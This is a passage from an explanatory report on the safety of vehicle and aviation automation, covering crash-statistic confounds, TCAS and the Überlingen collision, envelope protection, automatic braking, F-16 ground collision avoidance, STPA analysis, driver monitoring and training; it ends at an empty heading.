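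Seafarers have a reason not to be frank about alarms, since sailing with the watch alarm off may be illegal. Even anonymous surveys would probably undercount the practice, but they would include officers whose voyages ended safely. They could therefore show whether the reluctance that MAIB describes is common or occurs mainly on ships that crash.

### Confounding, exposure and under-reporting

Confounding occurs when the groups in a comparison differ in some other way that affects the result. HLDI found that the reduction in property damage claims was about twice as large for BMWs with emergency braking and adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the vehicle ahead, as for BMWs with emergency braking alone. Cicchino later learned that the cars with cruise control also had a better braking system, which used a camera as well as radar, so she could not separate its effect from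 that of the cruise control.

Driverless cars often carry nobody, which confounds comparisons of their injury rates with those of human-driven cars. In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Jang (2026) found that someone was hurt in 28% of the more serious driverless crashes, compared with 66% of similar crashes involving human-driven cars. When the driverless car had passengers, the figure was 44%, so empty cars account for about 42% of the gap. Having fewer people at risk is a benefit, but it is not evidence of better driving, and Teoh and colleagues warn that extra traffic from empty taxis could cancel out that benefit.

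Exposure means the amount and kind of travel in which a crash could have happened. In 2021, interstate motorways carried 26% of American traffic but had 10% of the crashes, so their crash rate was about a third of the rate on other roads. If drivers used a system with no effect on safety only on interstates, it would appear to prevent about two-thirds of crashes. When Goodall adjusted Tesla's published figures for motorway driving, the gap in crash rates between driving with and without Autopilot was smaller than the company had reported.

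The unit of counting can mislead in the same way. In 2022 the United States had 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles, because most crashes involve more than one vehicle. Waymo points out that a company counts each of its own vehicles that crashes. Comparing that company's rate with the national crash rate would make an average fleet look about 75% worse than average.

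People do not report about half of all crashes to the police, while companies operating driverless cars had to report almost every contact. In the IIHS study, Waymo's driverless cars had 372 reported incidents, or 7.4 per million miles. Counting them all would have made Waymo's rate 83% higher than that of human drivers. Teoh and colleagues counted only the incidents they judged a person would have reported, which made it 68% lower, so their conclusion depends on that judgment. To check it, they looked at police involvement. The police were involved in 68% of the crashes they judged reportable and 16% of the rest, which suggests that their judgment was roughly right.

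The companies also write the descriptions used to make such judgments. Jang had a language model read them and decide which vehicle had struck the other. The model identified only seven of the 26 crashes in which the recorded points of contact showed that the driverless car had struck the other vehicle. Teoh and colleagues used the same kind of descriptions, so they might have missed some of these crashes too, but this does not seem to have distorted their result, at least for rear-end crashes. From the points of contact, Jang estimates that driverless cars hit the vehicle ahead about 12 times for every 100 times that another vehicle hits them from behind. The IIHS counts of two and 13 give a similar ratio, about 15 to 100.

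## Evidence on machines that correct human errors

In most of the cases so far, a person was supposed to catch the automation's failures. Fitts and his co-authors recommended in 1951 that machines monitor people instead. Many vehicles now have systems that do this, and they differ in how much authority they have.

| Authority | Example | Trigger | Action | How the operator can overrule it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
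| Warn | Ground-proximity warning | Aircraft heading for terrain | Sounds an alarm | By not responding |
| Advise | TCAS, for collisions between aircraft | Another aircraft about 35 seconds away | Specifies a climb or descent | By not complying, though the rules allow this only if complying would be dangerous |
| Resist | Envelope protection | Pilot's command would exceed a limit | Holds the aircraft at the limit, or makes the control harder to move | By pulling harder on some aircraft, or by switching off computers on others |
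| Act | Automatic braking, ground collision avoidance, emergency landing | Crash imminent, or pilot unresponsive | Operates the controls | Usually with a pedal, switch or button |

### Ground-proximity warning

Pilots sometimes fly a working aircraft into a hillside because they are mistaken about where they are. The first ground-proximity warning systems, which American airlines had to install from the mid-1970s, used a radio altimeter pointing straight down. They sounded an alarm if, for example, the ground was rising towards the aircraft too quickly. The altimeter measured height above the ground directly, so a navigation error did not affect it.

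Early ground proximity warning systems used an altimeter that points down, so they gave little notice of a steep slope ahead. In 1979 an Air New Zealand DC-10 hit Mount Erebus in Antarctica about six seconds after the alarm began, killing all 257 people on board. The crew did not know that the airline had changed the route in the navigation computer. Warning systems from the 1990s compare the aircraft's position with a stored map of the terrain and can give up to a minute's warning.

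Collisions with terrain became much rarer as cockpit warning systems spread. But navigation also improved, and air traffic controllers received low-altitude alarms too, so accident rates cannot show how much of the decline the cockpit warnings caused.

The stored map also gave pilots a new reason to doubt the alarm. In 2012 a Sukhoi Superjet on a demonstration flight from Jakarta was approaching Mount Salak in cloud when the warning sounded, 38 seconds before impact. The captain thought the map was wrong and switched the system off. All 45 people on board died. Indonesia's investigators found in a simulation that he could have responded up to 24 seconds after the first warning and still cleared the mountain.

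### How TCAS separates two aircraft

The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) prevents collisions in the air and works independently of air traffic control. It sends radio queries to nearby aircraft, whose transponders reply with their height, and calculates the time until the two aircraft are closest. FAA's *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200* gives the thresholds above 20,000 feet. At 48 seconds, the pilots hear "traffic, traffic" and should look for the other aircraft. At 35 seconds, they receive a resolution advisory, which specifies a vertical manoeuvre such as a climb or descent.

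If both aircraft have TCAS, the two units coordinate so that one crew is told to climb and the other to descend. The software avoids making the aircraft cross altitudes, so the lower one normally descends. Each pilot should respond within five seconds and climb or descend at 1,500 feet per minute.

Suppose two aircraft are at the same height, and each pilot takes five seconds to react and three more to reach the required rate of climb or descent. After 35 seconds each aircraft has moved about 700 feet, so they pass 1,400 feet apart. If only one pilot responds, they pass 700 feet apart. If one pilot goes the wrong way at the same rate, the aircraft stay at the same height as each other and may collide.

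### The Überlingen collision

On the night of 1 July 2002, a DHL Boeing 757 with two pilots and a Bashkirian Airlines Tupolev Tu-154 with 69 people on board were on crossing courses at 36,000 feet over Überlingen in southern Germany. The fullest account is *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004) by the BFU, Germany's air accident investigation agency.

A controller in Zurich was responsible for both aircraft. He was working alone because his colleague had gone to rest, a practice that management had tolerated for years. He was also handling a delayed Airbus, which required a second screen and radio frequency. Technicians had put the radar system into a fallback mode that removed its visual collision alert, and he did not know the alert was missing. The main telephone system was off for maintenance. A controller in Karlsruhe, who had received an alert two minutes before the collision, tried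 eleven times to call Zurich and could not get through.

| Seconds before collision | Boeing | Tupolev | Zurich controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | Traffic alert | Traffic alert | |
| 43 | | | Tells the Tupolev to descend quickly |
| 36 | TCAS advises a descent, and the captain complies | TCAS advises a climb as the crew begin to descend | |
| 29 | Descending | Descending | Repeats the instruction |
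| 22 | TCAS advises a faster descent | Descending | |
| 13 | Crew report a "TCAS descent" | Descending | Does not hear the report, because the Airbus is calling |
| 8 | Descending | TCAS advises a faster climb | Busy with the Airbus |
| 0 | Collision at 34,890 feet | Collision at 34,890 feet | |

The Tupolev's copilot, who had no official duties on the flight, pointed out that TCAS was advising a climb. The instructor in command replied that the controller was guiding them down. The controller saw the Tupolev start to descend, thought he had solved the problem and turned back to the Airbus. All 71 people on the two aircraft died.

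Both crews were following what their airlines had taught them. The Tupolev's manual treated the controller's instructions as the most important protection against collision and TCAS as an additional aid. The Boeing crew's training put TCAS first. International guidance told pilots to use their best judgement, so it did not settle which should take priority.

The BFU concluded that the controller's instruction, though late, would have prevented the collision if TCAS had not reacted. The Boeing would have stayed level while the Tupolev descended. The FAA notes that the aircraft would also have missed each other if both crews had followed TCAS. Instead, the controller and TCAS undid each other's corrections, a danger that multiplying their failure rates would not have revealed.

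TCAS could reverse an advisory if a crew went the wrong way, but only under strict conditions that prevented frequent changes of direction. One condition required the aircraft to be more than 100 feet apart already in the new direction. The two aircraft were descending together and did not meet the conditions.

### The rule change and how pilots respond

There had been a warning in January 2001, when a controller in Japan confused two airliners' flight numbers. One crew obeyed him and the other obeyed TCAS, so both descended. A violent last-moment manoeuvre prevented a collision but seriously injured nine people.

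After Überlingen, the BFU recommended that pilots follow a resolution advisory even if a controller says otherwise, unless doing so would be too dangerous. ICAO, the United Nations aviation agency, strengthened its rules accordingly from 27 November 2003. Pilots must not manoeuvre against an advisory. A 2008 version of the software can also reverse an advisory in more cases where two aircraft climb or descend together.

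The rule has not always stopped crews from following a controller over TCAS, the onboard collision-avoidance system. Two airliners came within 50 feet vertically and 0.6 nautical miles horizontally near Bern in 2011, according to a summary of a Swiss investigation that Squawk7777 (2013) posted on a pilots' forum. One crew had begun to follow TCAS, then switched to the controller's instructions.

In *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs*, Michalski and Drozdowski (2022) used a year of European radar data to measure how well pilots complied with 1,176 resolution advisories (RAs) that lasted at least eight seconds. A strict method compared each aircraft's vertical speed with the required one, and a more lenient method allowed for the pilot's reaction time and the aircraft's limited acceleration.

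| Pilots' response | After 8 seconds | After 12 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, strict method | 37.9% | 55.1% |
| Correct, lenient method | 55.0% | 53.7% |
| Right direction but too weak, lenient method | 31.4% | 28.4% |

More than 80% of pilots went the right way by the lenient method, but many responded too slowly. Correct responses to plain climb and descend advisories never exceeded 33%. FlightGlobal reported that the study's first version found up to 22% of pilots going the wrong way. The figure was about 5% for climb and descend advisories by the lenient method, and Michalski and Drozdowski suspect that the strict method overcounts these errors. The timing is also imprecise because the radar updates every four seconds. Aircraft passed further apart vertically when pilots complied, but there were too few dangerous cases for firm conclusions.

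The study did not examine why pilots respond badly. Lack of practice may contribute, since the data contain about one advisory per 7,000 flight hours, or about one every nine years for a pilot who flies 800 hours a year. False alarms may also contribute. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, two simple situations have produced more than half of all European advisories. In one, an aircraft climbs quickly towards its assigned height, 1,000 feet below another aircraft, and TCAS cannot detect that the climbing aircraft is about to level off.

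Airbus responded by letting the autopilot on newer aircraft fly the advisory itself while the pilots monitor it. Airbus' *Preventing mid-air collisions with smart automation* (2023) presents this as a way to avoid excessive or incorrect reactions. SKYbrary's *Autopilot/Flight Director (AP/FD) TCAS capability* reports that about a third of A330s and A320-family aircraft had the function by September 2021. SESAR, a European air traffic research programme, found a significant safety benefit in computer models if the automatic response began within four seconds, but this still needs confirmation from actual flights.

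### Envelope protection

Envelope protection leaves the pilot flying but limits what the aircraft will do. In normal operation, an Airbus airliner will not bank beyond 67 degrees or raise its nose more than 30 degrees. If the pilot pulls the stick fully back, the computers hold the wings just below the angle at which they would stall. On the Boeing 777, the controls become heavier as the aircraft nears a limit, but the pilot can overcome the force.

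Hard limits let a pilot command an aircraft's maximum safe performance without having to judge where that maximum is. When an Airbus A320 lost thrust in both engines over New York in 2009, its captain could pull the sidestick fully back before landing on the Hudson River without risking a stall. But the limits also had a drawback. The NTSB found that the software softened his final command to raise the nose.

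These limits should prevent loss of control. Airbus's accident statistics show that fatal loss-of-control accidents fell by more than half between the last generation of jets without the limits and the first generation with them. This is better evidence that the limits work than the fall in accidents of all kinds, although other improvements may have contributed.

The protection can fail when its sensors give wrong readings. On a Lufthansa A321 flying from Bilbao to Munich in November 2014, two of the three angle-of-attack sensors froze at nearly the same angle. The computers rejected the third, which was correct, and pushed the nose down to prevent a stall that was not happening. The aircraft lost about 4,000 feet. The pilots regained normal control by switching off some of the air data units, which disabled the protection. Qantas 72 had dived because of a different fault in the same kind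 of protection.

In 2008, an A320 crashed near Perpignan, France, after two of the sensors that measure the wing's angle to the airflow froze during the flight. Water had entered them when workers rinsed the aircraft. The crew deliberately slowed down to check the stall protection, but the sensors showed a safe angle and the protection did not work. The aircraft stalled, and all seven people on board died.

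### Automatic emergency braking

Using police reports, IIHS found that forward collision warning alone in cars reduced crashes into the vehicle ahead by 27%, while warning combined with automatic braking reduced them by 50%. Automatic braking can act even if a distracted or slow driver does not respond to the warning.

A larger study gives a similar figure for automatic emergency braking. PARTS, a partnership between carmakers and the American government, matched equipment records to police reports. MITRE's *Largest Automatic Emergency Braking Study Finds Systems Improving Over Time* (2025), which covers 98 million vehicles and 21.2 million crashes, reports a 49% reduction in front-to-rear crashes. The reduction rose from 46% for model years 2015 to 2017 to 52% for 2021 to 2023. Another MITRE analysis found up to 60% fewer rear-end crashes with injuries.

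The trend is less certain than the overall benefit. Shepardson (2025) notes in *Trump Administration Reviewing US Automatic Emergency Braking Rule* that 20 carmakers had fitted automatic emergency brakes to at least 95% of their vehicles by late 2023. That left few new cars without the brakes for comparison, and those may have differed in other ways.

Automatic braking reduced crashes with pedestrians, cyclists and other people outside vehicles by only 9%. These people are smaller than cars, may enter the road suddenly and are hard to detect at night. The average for rear-end crashes also hides weaknesses, such as the failure to brake for stopped cars in the BlueCruise crashes.

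The main new error that automatic braking introduces is braking when nothing is in the way. American regulators investigated nearly three million Hondas after drivers complained of this, some alleging crashes and injuries. The federal standard for automatic braking therefore includes tests in which the car must not brake hard, such as driving over a steel plate or between two parked cars.

NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024) confirms that the standard requires collision warnings and automatic braking, including for pedestrians, on all new light vehicles. According to the law firm Nelson Mullins' *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*, a court challenge to the standard has been on hold since February 2025, and the government said in March 2026 that it was preparing amendments. Another law firm, Sidley, reports that the amendments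 would change the compliance date and the tests. As of spring 2026, the compliance deadline was still September 2029.

### Ground collision avoidance in the F-16

The US Air Force began using automatic ground collision avoidance on its F-16 fighters in 2014, mainly to save pilots who black out in tight turns or lose track of which way is up. The computer repeatedly calculates the path the aircraft would follow if it rolled upright and pulled up hard at that moment. It compares this path with a terrain map and flies the manoeuvre only when the path is about to come within a set margin of the ground.

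The computer can wait a very long time before it intervenes. An F-16 diving at 45 degrees and 500 knots needs roughly 500 metres of height to recover in a pull-up at five times the force of gravity. At that height it is less than three seconds from hitting the ground. A pilot who intended to recover would almost always have started by then, so the computer rarely interrupts deliberate low flying.

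The developers' first aim was to do no harm, followed by not impeding the pilot and then preventing collisions. In test flights, pilots generally did not consider an activation a nuisance if it came within about a second and a half of the last moment they could have recovered the aircraft themselves. This gives a timing limit for activations, but measuring the nuisance rate would require counting needless activations per flight hour.

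By the early 2020s, the manufacturer credited the system with saving more than ten pilots. In one recorded case from 2016, a student blacked out in a hard turn and his aircraft dived at more than 600 knots. His instructor shouted at him to recover, but the computer pulled the aircraft up before the student could. Such recordings are unusually strong evidence because they show an aircraft seconds from impact and a pilot who is not responding. The system cannot prevent a collision with a mast that is missing from its map, and it has to stay off during landing.

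### The first emergency automatic landing

Garmin's Autoland takes over when a pilot can no longer fly. Its first emergency use was on 20 December 2025, when a Beechcraft King Air B200 flying from Aspen landed itself near Denver. Garmin confirmed the landing (Thurber, 2025, *King Air B200 Lands After Garmin Autoland Activation*).

The operator said that both pilots had remained conscious, although some details suggested that Autoland had rescued incapacitated pilots. ABC News' *Small plane lands itself safely with Autoland system* (2025) quotes the FAA as saying that the pilot had lost contact with controllers. Particle.news' *Garmin Autoland Executes First Real‑World Emergency Landing on King Air in Colorado* reports that automated radio messages announced "pilot incapacitation".

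FLYING's *Garmin Autoland Passes First Real-World Test* reports that an aircraft lost cabin pressure at 23,000 feet and Autoland activated by itself. The two pilots, the only people on board, put on oxygen masks and chose to leave Autoland on because the flying conditions were complex. Autoland landed the aircraft, which shows that it can complete an emergency flight. The pilots might have landed safely themselves, however, so the landing doesn't show that Autoland saved them. One success is also weak evidence of how often it would work.

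### What the successful systems share

Emergency braking and the F-16 system have the clearest benefits. Both have a narrow task, intervene late and seldom act needlessly, and their sensing does not depend on the operator's attention. Cases where one of these features was missing or insufficient help show how much each matters.

A machine that corrects human errors needs a narrow task, independence from the operator's mistake, and sensors that fail independently of one another. MCAS on the 737 MAX had a narrow task but relied on a single sensor. The Lufthansa flight shows that even three sensors may not be enough if two fail in the same way.

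A machine that takes control can intervene later than one that only warns. The F-16's computer can wait until the last moment because it begins the recovery at once. A warning has to come earlier, when the danger is less certain, because the pilot needs time to react. The ground-proximity warning at Mount Erebus came too late, while TCAS often sounds an alarm for aircraft that would have levelled off safely. Giving a machine more authority can therefore reduce false alarms, provided its sensors are reliable.

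False alarms matter because people switch off or ignore systems they distrust, as the Superjet's captain did and as ships' officers do with watch alarms. TCAS failed at Überlingen even though it had all four features: its task was narrow, it intervened in the last minute, the danger was real and its data were correct. It failed because the controller was correcting the same problem in a different way and nobody had made clear which instruction took priority.

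Rules about final authority should therefore depend on whether the person or the machine has the relevant information. TCAS coordinates with the other aircraft, and the controller at Überlingen could not see its advisories. It therefore makes sense for the advisory to take priority. The Lufthansa pilots could tell that their aircraft was not about to stall, so they needed a way to override the software. It may be reasonable to give a machine priority for a few seconds in a well-defined emergency, but pilots still need a quick way to disable it when its sensors are wrong.

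### Do these systems encourage risk-taking?

Safety devices may lead people to take more risks. In a study of Munich taxis in the 1980s, taxis with anti-lock brakes had about as many accidents as similar taxis without them. Observers who rode as passengers found that drivers with anti-lock brakes drove less carefully. These drivers seem to have used the better braking to drive faster or closer to other cars.

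Drivers have less reason to rely on automatic emergency braking than on anti-lock brakes. Anti-lock brakes help whenever a driver brakes hard on a slippery road, so drivers can learn to count on them. Automatic emergency braking intervenes rarely, abruptly and at the last moment, so drivers gain little by planning to use it.

The crash data also reflect any change in drivers' behaviour. Rear-end crashes still fell by about half, so drivers did not cancel out the benefit by following too closely, though they may have lost some of it. If the brakes would have prevented 60% of crashes with no change in behaviour, for example, a net reduction of 49% would mean that drivers were getting into dangerous situations about 28% more often. The rear-end figures also exclude any added risk of other crashes, such as running off the road at higher speed.

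## Evidence on helping people catch automation failures

Automatic braking and ground collision avoidance correct people's errors, but when the automation fails, the last safeguard is usually a person. Designers can try to prevent the failure, make it visible, keep the operator ready to respond, and limit the harm if nobody responds.

### Preventing the failure

A controller that compares two sensors can detect a disagreement, and with a third it can usually tell which one is wrong.

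A second sensor helps less when the same cause can disable both. Suppose each of two sensors fails once in 10,000 hours. If the failures are independent, both fail in the same hour once in 100 million hours. If 5% of failures come from something that disables both sensors, such as ice, both fail about once in 200,000 hours, or 500 times as often. A third identical sensor would add little protection against ice, but a different kind of sensor would add more. This is why a ship's officer should check a GPS position against radar or the depth of the water.

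Comparing sensors also requires extra software, which can have its own faults. When NASA flight-tested an experimental aircraft with two versions of its control software, every software problem that appeared was in the code that managed the duplication.

Sensor comparison addresses broken parts. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which the engineer Nancy Leveson has developed since 2004, also covers unsuitable rules and poor coordination. It treats an accident as a failure of control, which can happen even when every component works. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) describes the method.

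Suppose an officer near a reef tries to switch off the autopilot, but it stays on. An analyst would begin with the accident to prevent, a grounding, and the hazard that could lead to it, a ship heading for shallow water. The analyst would then diagram who controls what. The officer sends commands to the autopilot, the autopilot moves the rudder, and the bridge display shows the officer the result. Next, the analyst would consider four ways the command "autopilot off" could be unsafe.

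| Type of unsafe command | Example |
|---|---|
| Not given when needed | The officer tries to turn away from the reef with the autopilot on |
| Given when it causes a hazard | The officer switches it off with nobody ready to steer |
| Given too early, too late or in the wrong order | The officer turns the wheel first and switches off the autopilot afterwards |
| Stopped too soon or applied too long | Relevant only if the officer has to hold the button down |

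None of these describes this case, because the officer gave the right command at the right time. STPA covers commands that are not carried out in a separate step. A broken contact may stop the signal from reaching the autopilot. The signal may arrive but have no effect because another console has priority. Or the autopilot may disengage while a stuck valve holds the rudder where it was.

The analyst also considers what the officer will believe. The *STPA Handbook* warns that controllers, human or automatic, often assume that their earlier commands worked, especially if they get no feedback to the contrary. An officer who assumes an earlier command worked will turn the wheel, see no response and suspect the steering gear, much as the crew of the Manawanui suspected the thrusters.

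The analyst then turns each scenario into a requirement. The display should show what is controlling the rudder, not which button the officer pressed last. An alarm should sound if the rudder doesn't match the wheel for more than a few seconds. A separate switch should disconnect the autopilot from the steering gear. A list of possible component failures would probably include the broken contact, but it could easily omit the case where one console has priority over the other, because both consoles are working as designed.

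#### Does STPA find more than older methods?

*A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques* (Abdulkhaleq and Wagner, 2015) compared STPA with two older methods. In failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), analysts consider how each component could fail. In fault tree analysis, they start from the accident and work back to combinations of causes. Three groups of seven students used each method once, on software for train doors, anti-lock brakes or TCAS.

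| Method | Share of all safety requirements found | Share of requirement types found | Average time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| STPA | 44% | 70% | 116 |
| FMEA | 33% | 60% | 94 |
| Fault tree | 23% | 30% | 88 |

STPA took the longest but still produced slightly more requirements per minute than FMEA. However, the percentages are shares of the requirements the students found, not of all those they could have found, and trivial requirements count as much as vital ones. Each average also comes from only three group sessions.

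*Evaluation of System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) for Improving Aviation Safety* (Thomas and Van Houdt, 2024) describes a test of STPA by about 20 FAA specialists and others from NASA and from European, Brazilian and international aviation bodies. The participants applied STPA to real systems that had already been through the standard safety assessment, then compared their results with problems that had come to light in service, which they had not known about beforehand. They found real flaws that the earlier teams had missed, and most believed STPA would have caught the 737 MAX's problems more reliably than current methods.

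The discovery of unknown flaws is better evidence than the participants' opinion about the 737 MAX, because they formed that opinion after the crashes. The project did not take a whole aircraft through certification, and much of its evidence came from surveys. Thomas co-wrote the handbook for the method, and Van Houdt was one of the project's FAA sponsors.

STPA's main practical weakness is the amount of material it produces. *Safety Analysis of eVTOL Operations based on STPA* (2025), a study of electric air taxis in British airspace, identified 317 unsafe control actions. The analysts examined the causes of only the 110 with the highest priority, which produced 432 requirements. They cut the requirements to 124, of which 56 exposed gaps in existing rules or procedures. STPA does not supply the probabilities needed to rank unsafe control actions, so a dangerous scenario could be among the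 207 set aside.

Researchers have also adapted STPA to the errors that operators make with automation. *System theoretic process analysis for identification of sources of mode confusion* (Bishop, Harrington and colleagues, 2023) tailors it to cases in which an operator misunderstands what the automation is doing. In an MIT thesis, Megan France used an extended version to compare how four automated parking designs might affect the driver's behaviour. Both adaptations let designers look for mode errors before they build anything.

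### Showing what the automation is doing

A mode display helps only if each label has one meaning. Feary and Roth point out that on Turkish Airlines Flight 1951, one autothrottle label covered two behaviours. Giving each behaviour its own label would be an easy fix, but the pilots would still have to look at the label and know what it implied.

Physical controls can show the automation's state where the operator acts. In *Bring Buttons Back*, Goedicke, Sirkin and colleagues (2026) propose switches that move when the automation changes something, as the sliders on some sound-mixing desks do. Such an autopilot switch would flip to "off" only when the autopilot had disengaged. Other controls would stiffen when they were unsafe to use, or rise out of the panel when the operator needed them.

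Goedicke and colleagues have built early prototypes but have not tested whether the idea prevents errors. The Turkish accident is a reason for caution, because the throttle levers on a Boeing 737 move when the autothrottle changes engine power, yet the crew did not notice the problem in time.

Euro NCAP has also begun to reward physical controls for some essential functions in cars. *Euro NCAP*, by the European road safety organisation ETSC, describes this as a reaction against touchscreen-only designs. Physical controls should reduce the time drivers spend looking at a screen, but a wiper switch does not show them what the automation is doing.

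A display can also show how much correction the automation is applying. In 1985 an engine on a China Airlines Boeing 747 lost power over the Pacific. The autopilot kept the wings level by applying more and more correction, without alerting the crew that it was near its limit. When the captain disconnected it, the aircraft rolled over and fell more than 30,000 feet before he regained control.

In *Joint Activity Design Heuristics for Enhancing Human-Machine Collaboration*, Jalaeian, Morey and Rayo (2025) recommend using graphs that are always visible rather than pop-up warnings in complex and uncertain situations, and showing each value next to its recent history. For example, a graph of the last hour's rudder angles could reveal a steering fault that an autopilot was correcting without alerting the crew. They drew their 14 guidelines from 120 articles and revised them after feedback from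 21 practitioners, but did not measure whether displays that follow the guidelines make operators safer.

Experiments on showing operators more about what the automation is doing and why have had mixed results. Van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir reviewed 17 of them in *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (2022). The extra information tended to improve operators' awareness and performance, often without adding to their workload, but the benefit varied with the task. One reason may be that explanations take time to read. They can also make a wrong recommendation more convincing. For crewless ships, Zhang and colleagues propose a display that estimates how busy the operator is and adjusts how much it explains. This might reduce overload, but it would add another automatic function that could fail unnoticed.

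### Monitoring the driver

A better display does not help a driver who is looking at a phone. Driver monitoring systems are designed to correct this inattention, and road studies show that drivers adapt to whatever the system measures.

In a month-long study by IIHS and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, drivers were much more likely to check their phones or eat when using Volvo's partial automation than when driving unassisted, according to CDOT's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems*. Some did so more often as they got used to the system. The researchers could not attribute the differences between the study's three groups to changes in Volvo's software.

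A second study followed 14 people through their first month with Tesla's Autopilot. The car judged attention only by the force of the driver's hands on the wheel, according to IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems*. Dealership Guy (2024), a trade newsletter, reports 3,858 warnings in just over 12,000 miles, or about one every three miles. Over the month, the drivers answered warnings faster, and fewer warnings escalated. The drivers had learned when they could ignore the road without setting off the next stage, so a carmaker looking only at the escalations might wrongly conclude that they had become more attentive.

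A driver-monitoring camera is harder to fool than a sensor in the steering wheel, but the BlueCruise crashes showed that short glances or a well-placed phone can mislead it. NTSB (2026) has asked NHTSA to require monitoring without these weaknesses in every new car with partial automation. Alerts can bring a distracted driver's eyes back to the road, but they don't reduce alcohol impairment. NTSB also repeated an earlier request for equipment that detects such impairment and limits the car's operation.

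Rating bodies have put pressure on carmakers without waiting for new laws. According to PropertyCasualty360's *Most partially automated vehicles lack proper safeguards, IIHS reports* (2024), IIHS gives a "good" rating only to systems that monitor the driver's gaze and hands, use several kinds of escalating alert, involve the driver in lane changes and switch off if the seat belt is unfastened. None of the 14 systems it tested met all its requirements for driver monitoring.

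Timing varied widely in the tests. IIHS's *First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do* describes one system that began an emergency slowdown after 16 seconds. Seven others had not combined two types of alert, such as a sound and a light, within 15 seconds. A car at 110 kilometres per hour travels about 460 metres in 15 seconds.

Ford's systems met nearly all the monitoring requirements, according to the copy of the release on InsuranceNewsNet. They reacted at once when testers covered the driver's face or the camera, but did not detect when the driver's hands were busy with something else, a common form of distraction. IIHS published these results in the same month as the Philadelphia crash.

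Euro NCAP has since made its tests more demanding. ETSC reports that a car must now continuously track the driver's eyes and head to earn five stars. Euro NCAP's *Driver Monitoring Test Procedure* (2026) includes an evaluation on public roads as well as track tests, and covers accessories that partly hide the driver's face. These tests should expose more weaknesses, but they would still miss a driver who, like some in the Volvo test-track experiment, watches a hazard and waits for the car to act.

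### Practice and training

Another way to keep operators ready is to give them the work back from time to time. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy tested this in *Effects of Adaptive Task Allocation on Monitoring of Automated Systems* (1996). People flew a simulation for three 30-minute sessions, tracking a target and managing fuel by hand while automation monitored the engines. Halfway through the second session, one group took over the engine task for ten minutes. A second group took it over only if they had been monitoring poorly, and the rest never took it over.

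All the groups detected few automation failures in the first 40 minutes. The two groups that then worked manually for ten minutes detected significantly more after the automation resumed. A short spell of manual work can therefore improve monitoring as well as preserve skill, but the experiment was too short to show how often an officer on a long voyage would need to repeat it.

Each return to manual control is also a changeover, and changeovers can cause errors, as one did on the John S. McCain. Officers should therefore practise hand steering in open water, where a mistake would do little harm.

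Training can also include automation failures. In *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids* (2008), Bahner, Hüper and Manzey had 24 people run a simulated process plant with an aid that diagnosed faults. Some had met wrong diagnoses during training, while others had only been told that the aid could be wrong. The researchers knew which readings a person would need to verify each diagnosis, so they had a proper standard for measuring complacency, which most earlier experiments lacked.

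People who had experienced failures checked significantly more of the necessary readings, but not all of them. Experience seems to work better than a warning, such as the half-hour course that failed to protect many of the Volvo drivers. But some Volvo drivers whose car had drifted out of its lane still crashed later, perhaps because they had learned to expect trouble with steering rather than braking.

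Training may work better when the failures vary. In *Training Pilots for Unexpected Events* (2018), Landman and colleagues had two groups of pilots practise handling control problems in a simulator. One group met the problems in a predictable form, while the other had varied scenarios that they could not anticipate. The second group later coped better with a new, surprise problem, although the experiment did not follow the pilots into airline service. Pilots in conventional training often know which failure is coming, so they don't practise diagnosing it. Unpredictable training is harder to run, however, because crews talk to each other and soon know what to expect.

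### Sharing the steering

The driver of a car that steers itself can lose touch with what the steering is doing. In shared steering, the driver and the automation both act on the wheel, and each can feel the other's force. In a simple version, the automation applies a turning force, or torque, of:

torque = *k* × (angle the automation wants − actual angle of the wheel)

The designer chooses *k*, the torque applied to the wheel for each degree between its actual angle and the automation's target angle. If *k* is half a newton metre per degree and the driver holds the wheel four degrees from the target, he feels a pull of two newton metres, which he can easily resist. A higher *k* corrects an inattentive driver more firmly, but it makes the driver work harder when the automation is wrong. If the automation stops working, the pull disappears, and a driver with his hands on the wheel should feel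 the change before the car leaves its lane.

The evidence from owners is encouraging but indirect. IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* surveyed owners about systems that let drivers make small steering adjustments without switching the automation off. Owners of cars with such systems were 40% to 48% less likely than other owners to say that they would keep their hands off the wheel. However, their answers may not match how they actually drive, and careful drivers might have been more likely to choose these cars. Most owners also believed that their car allowed such adjustments whether it did or not, so some would be surprised when a small correction switched the automation off.

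### Stopping when nobody responds

If the driver ignores every alert, the car can slow down and stop. Euro NCAP's 2026 tests reward cars that detect an unresponsive driver and come to a controlled halt. Some cars also lock the driver out of the automation for a while after repeated warnings. In IIHS's *Despite warnings, many people treat partially automated vehicles as self-driving*, about 40% of owners whose cars had this feature said they had been locked out, although some had confused a lockout with a brief interruption.

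An automatic stop takes time. If a car at 110 kilometres per hour waits 16 seconds for its driver and then brakes gently, at 2 metres per second squared, it travels about 490 metres before it begins to slow and another 230 metres before it stops. For half a minute, the car depends on the same automation that the driver was supposed to be supervising. The stop therefore works well if the driver has fainted and the automation is sound, but poorly if the automation has failed too.

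Stopping can also be dangerous. A car that stops in its lane to protect an unconscious driver creates the same hazard for the cars behind as the stopped cars in San Antonio and Philadelphia did. Moving to the hard shoulder is usually safer, but the car then has to change lanes without a driver to check its decisions. The Cruise taxi in San Francisco dragged a pedestrian while pulling over.

The test protocols check whether the car slows and stops as intended, but not whether stopping prevents more injuries than it causes. That depends on where the car stops and what the traffic behind it does. The safe action for a ship depends even more on location. A ship that stops its engines in open water may gain hours to find a fault, but one drifting at one knot toward a reef a mile away has only an hour. An aircraft cannot stop in flight, so its equivalent is an automatic landing such as Garmin's.

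### Better attention and fewer accidents

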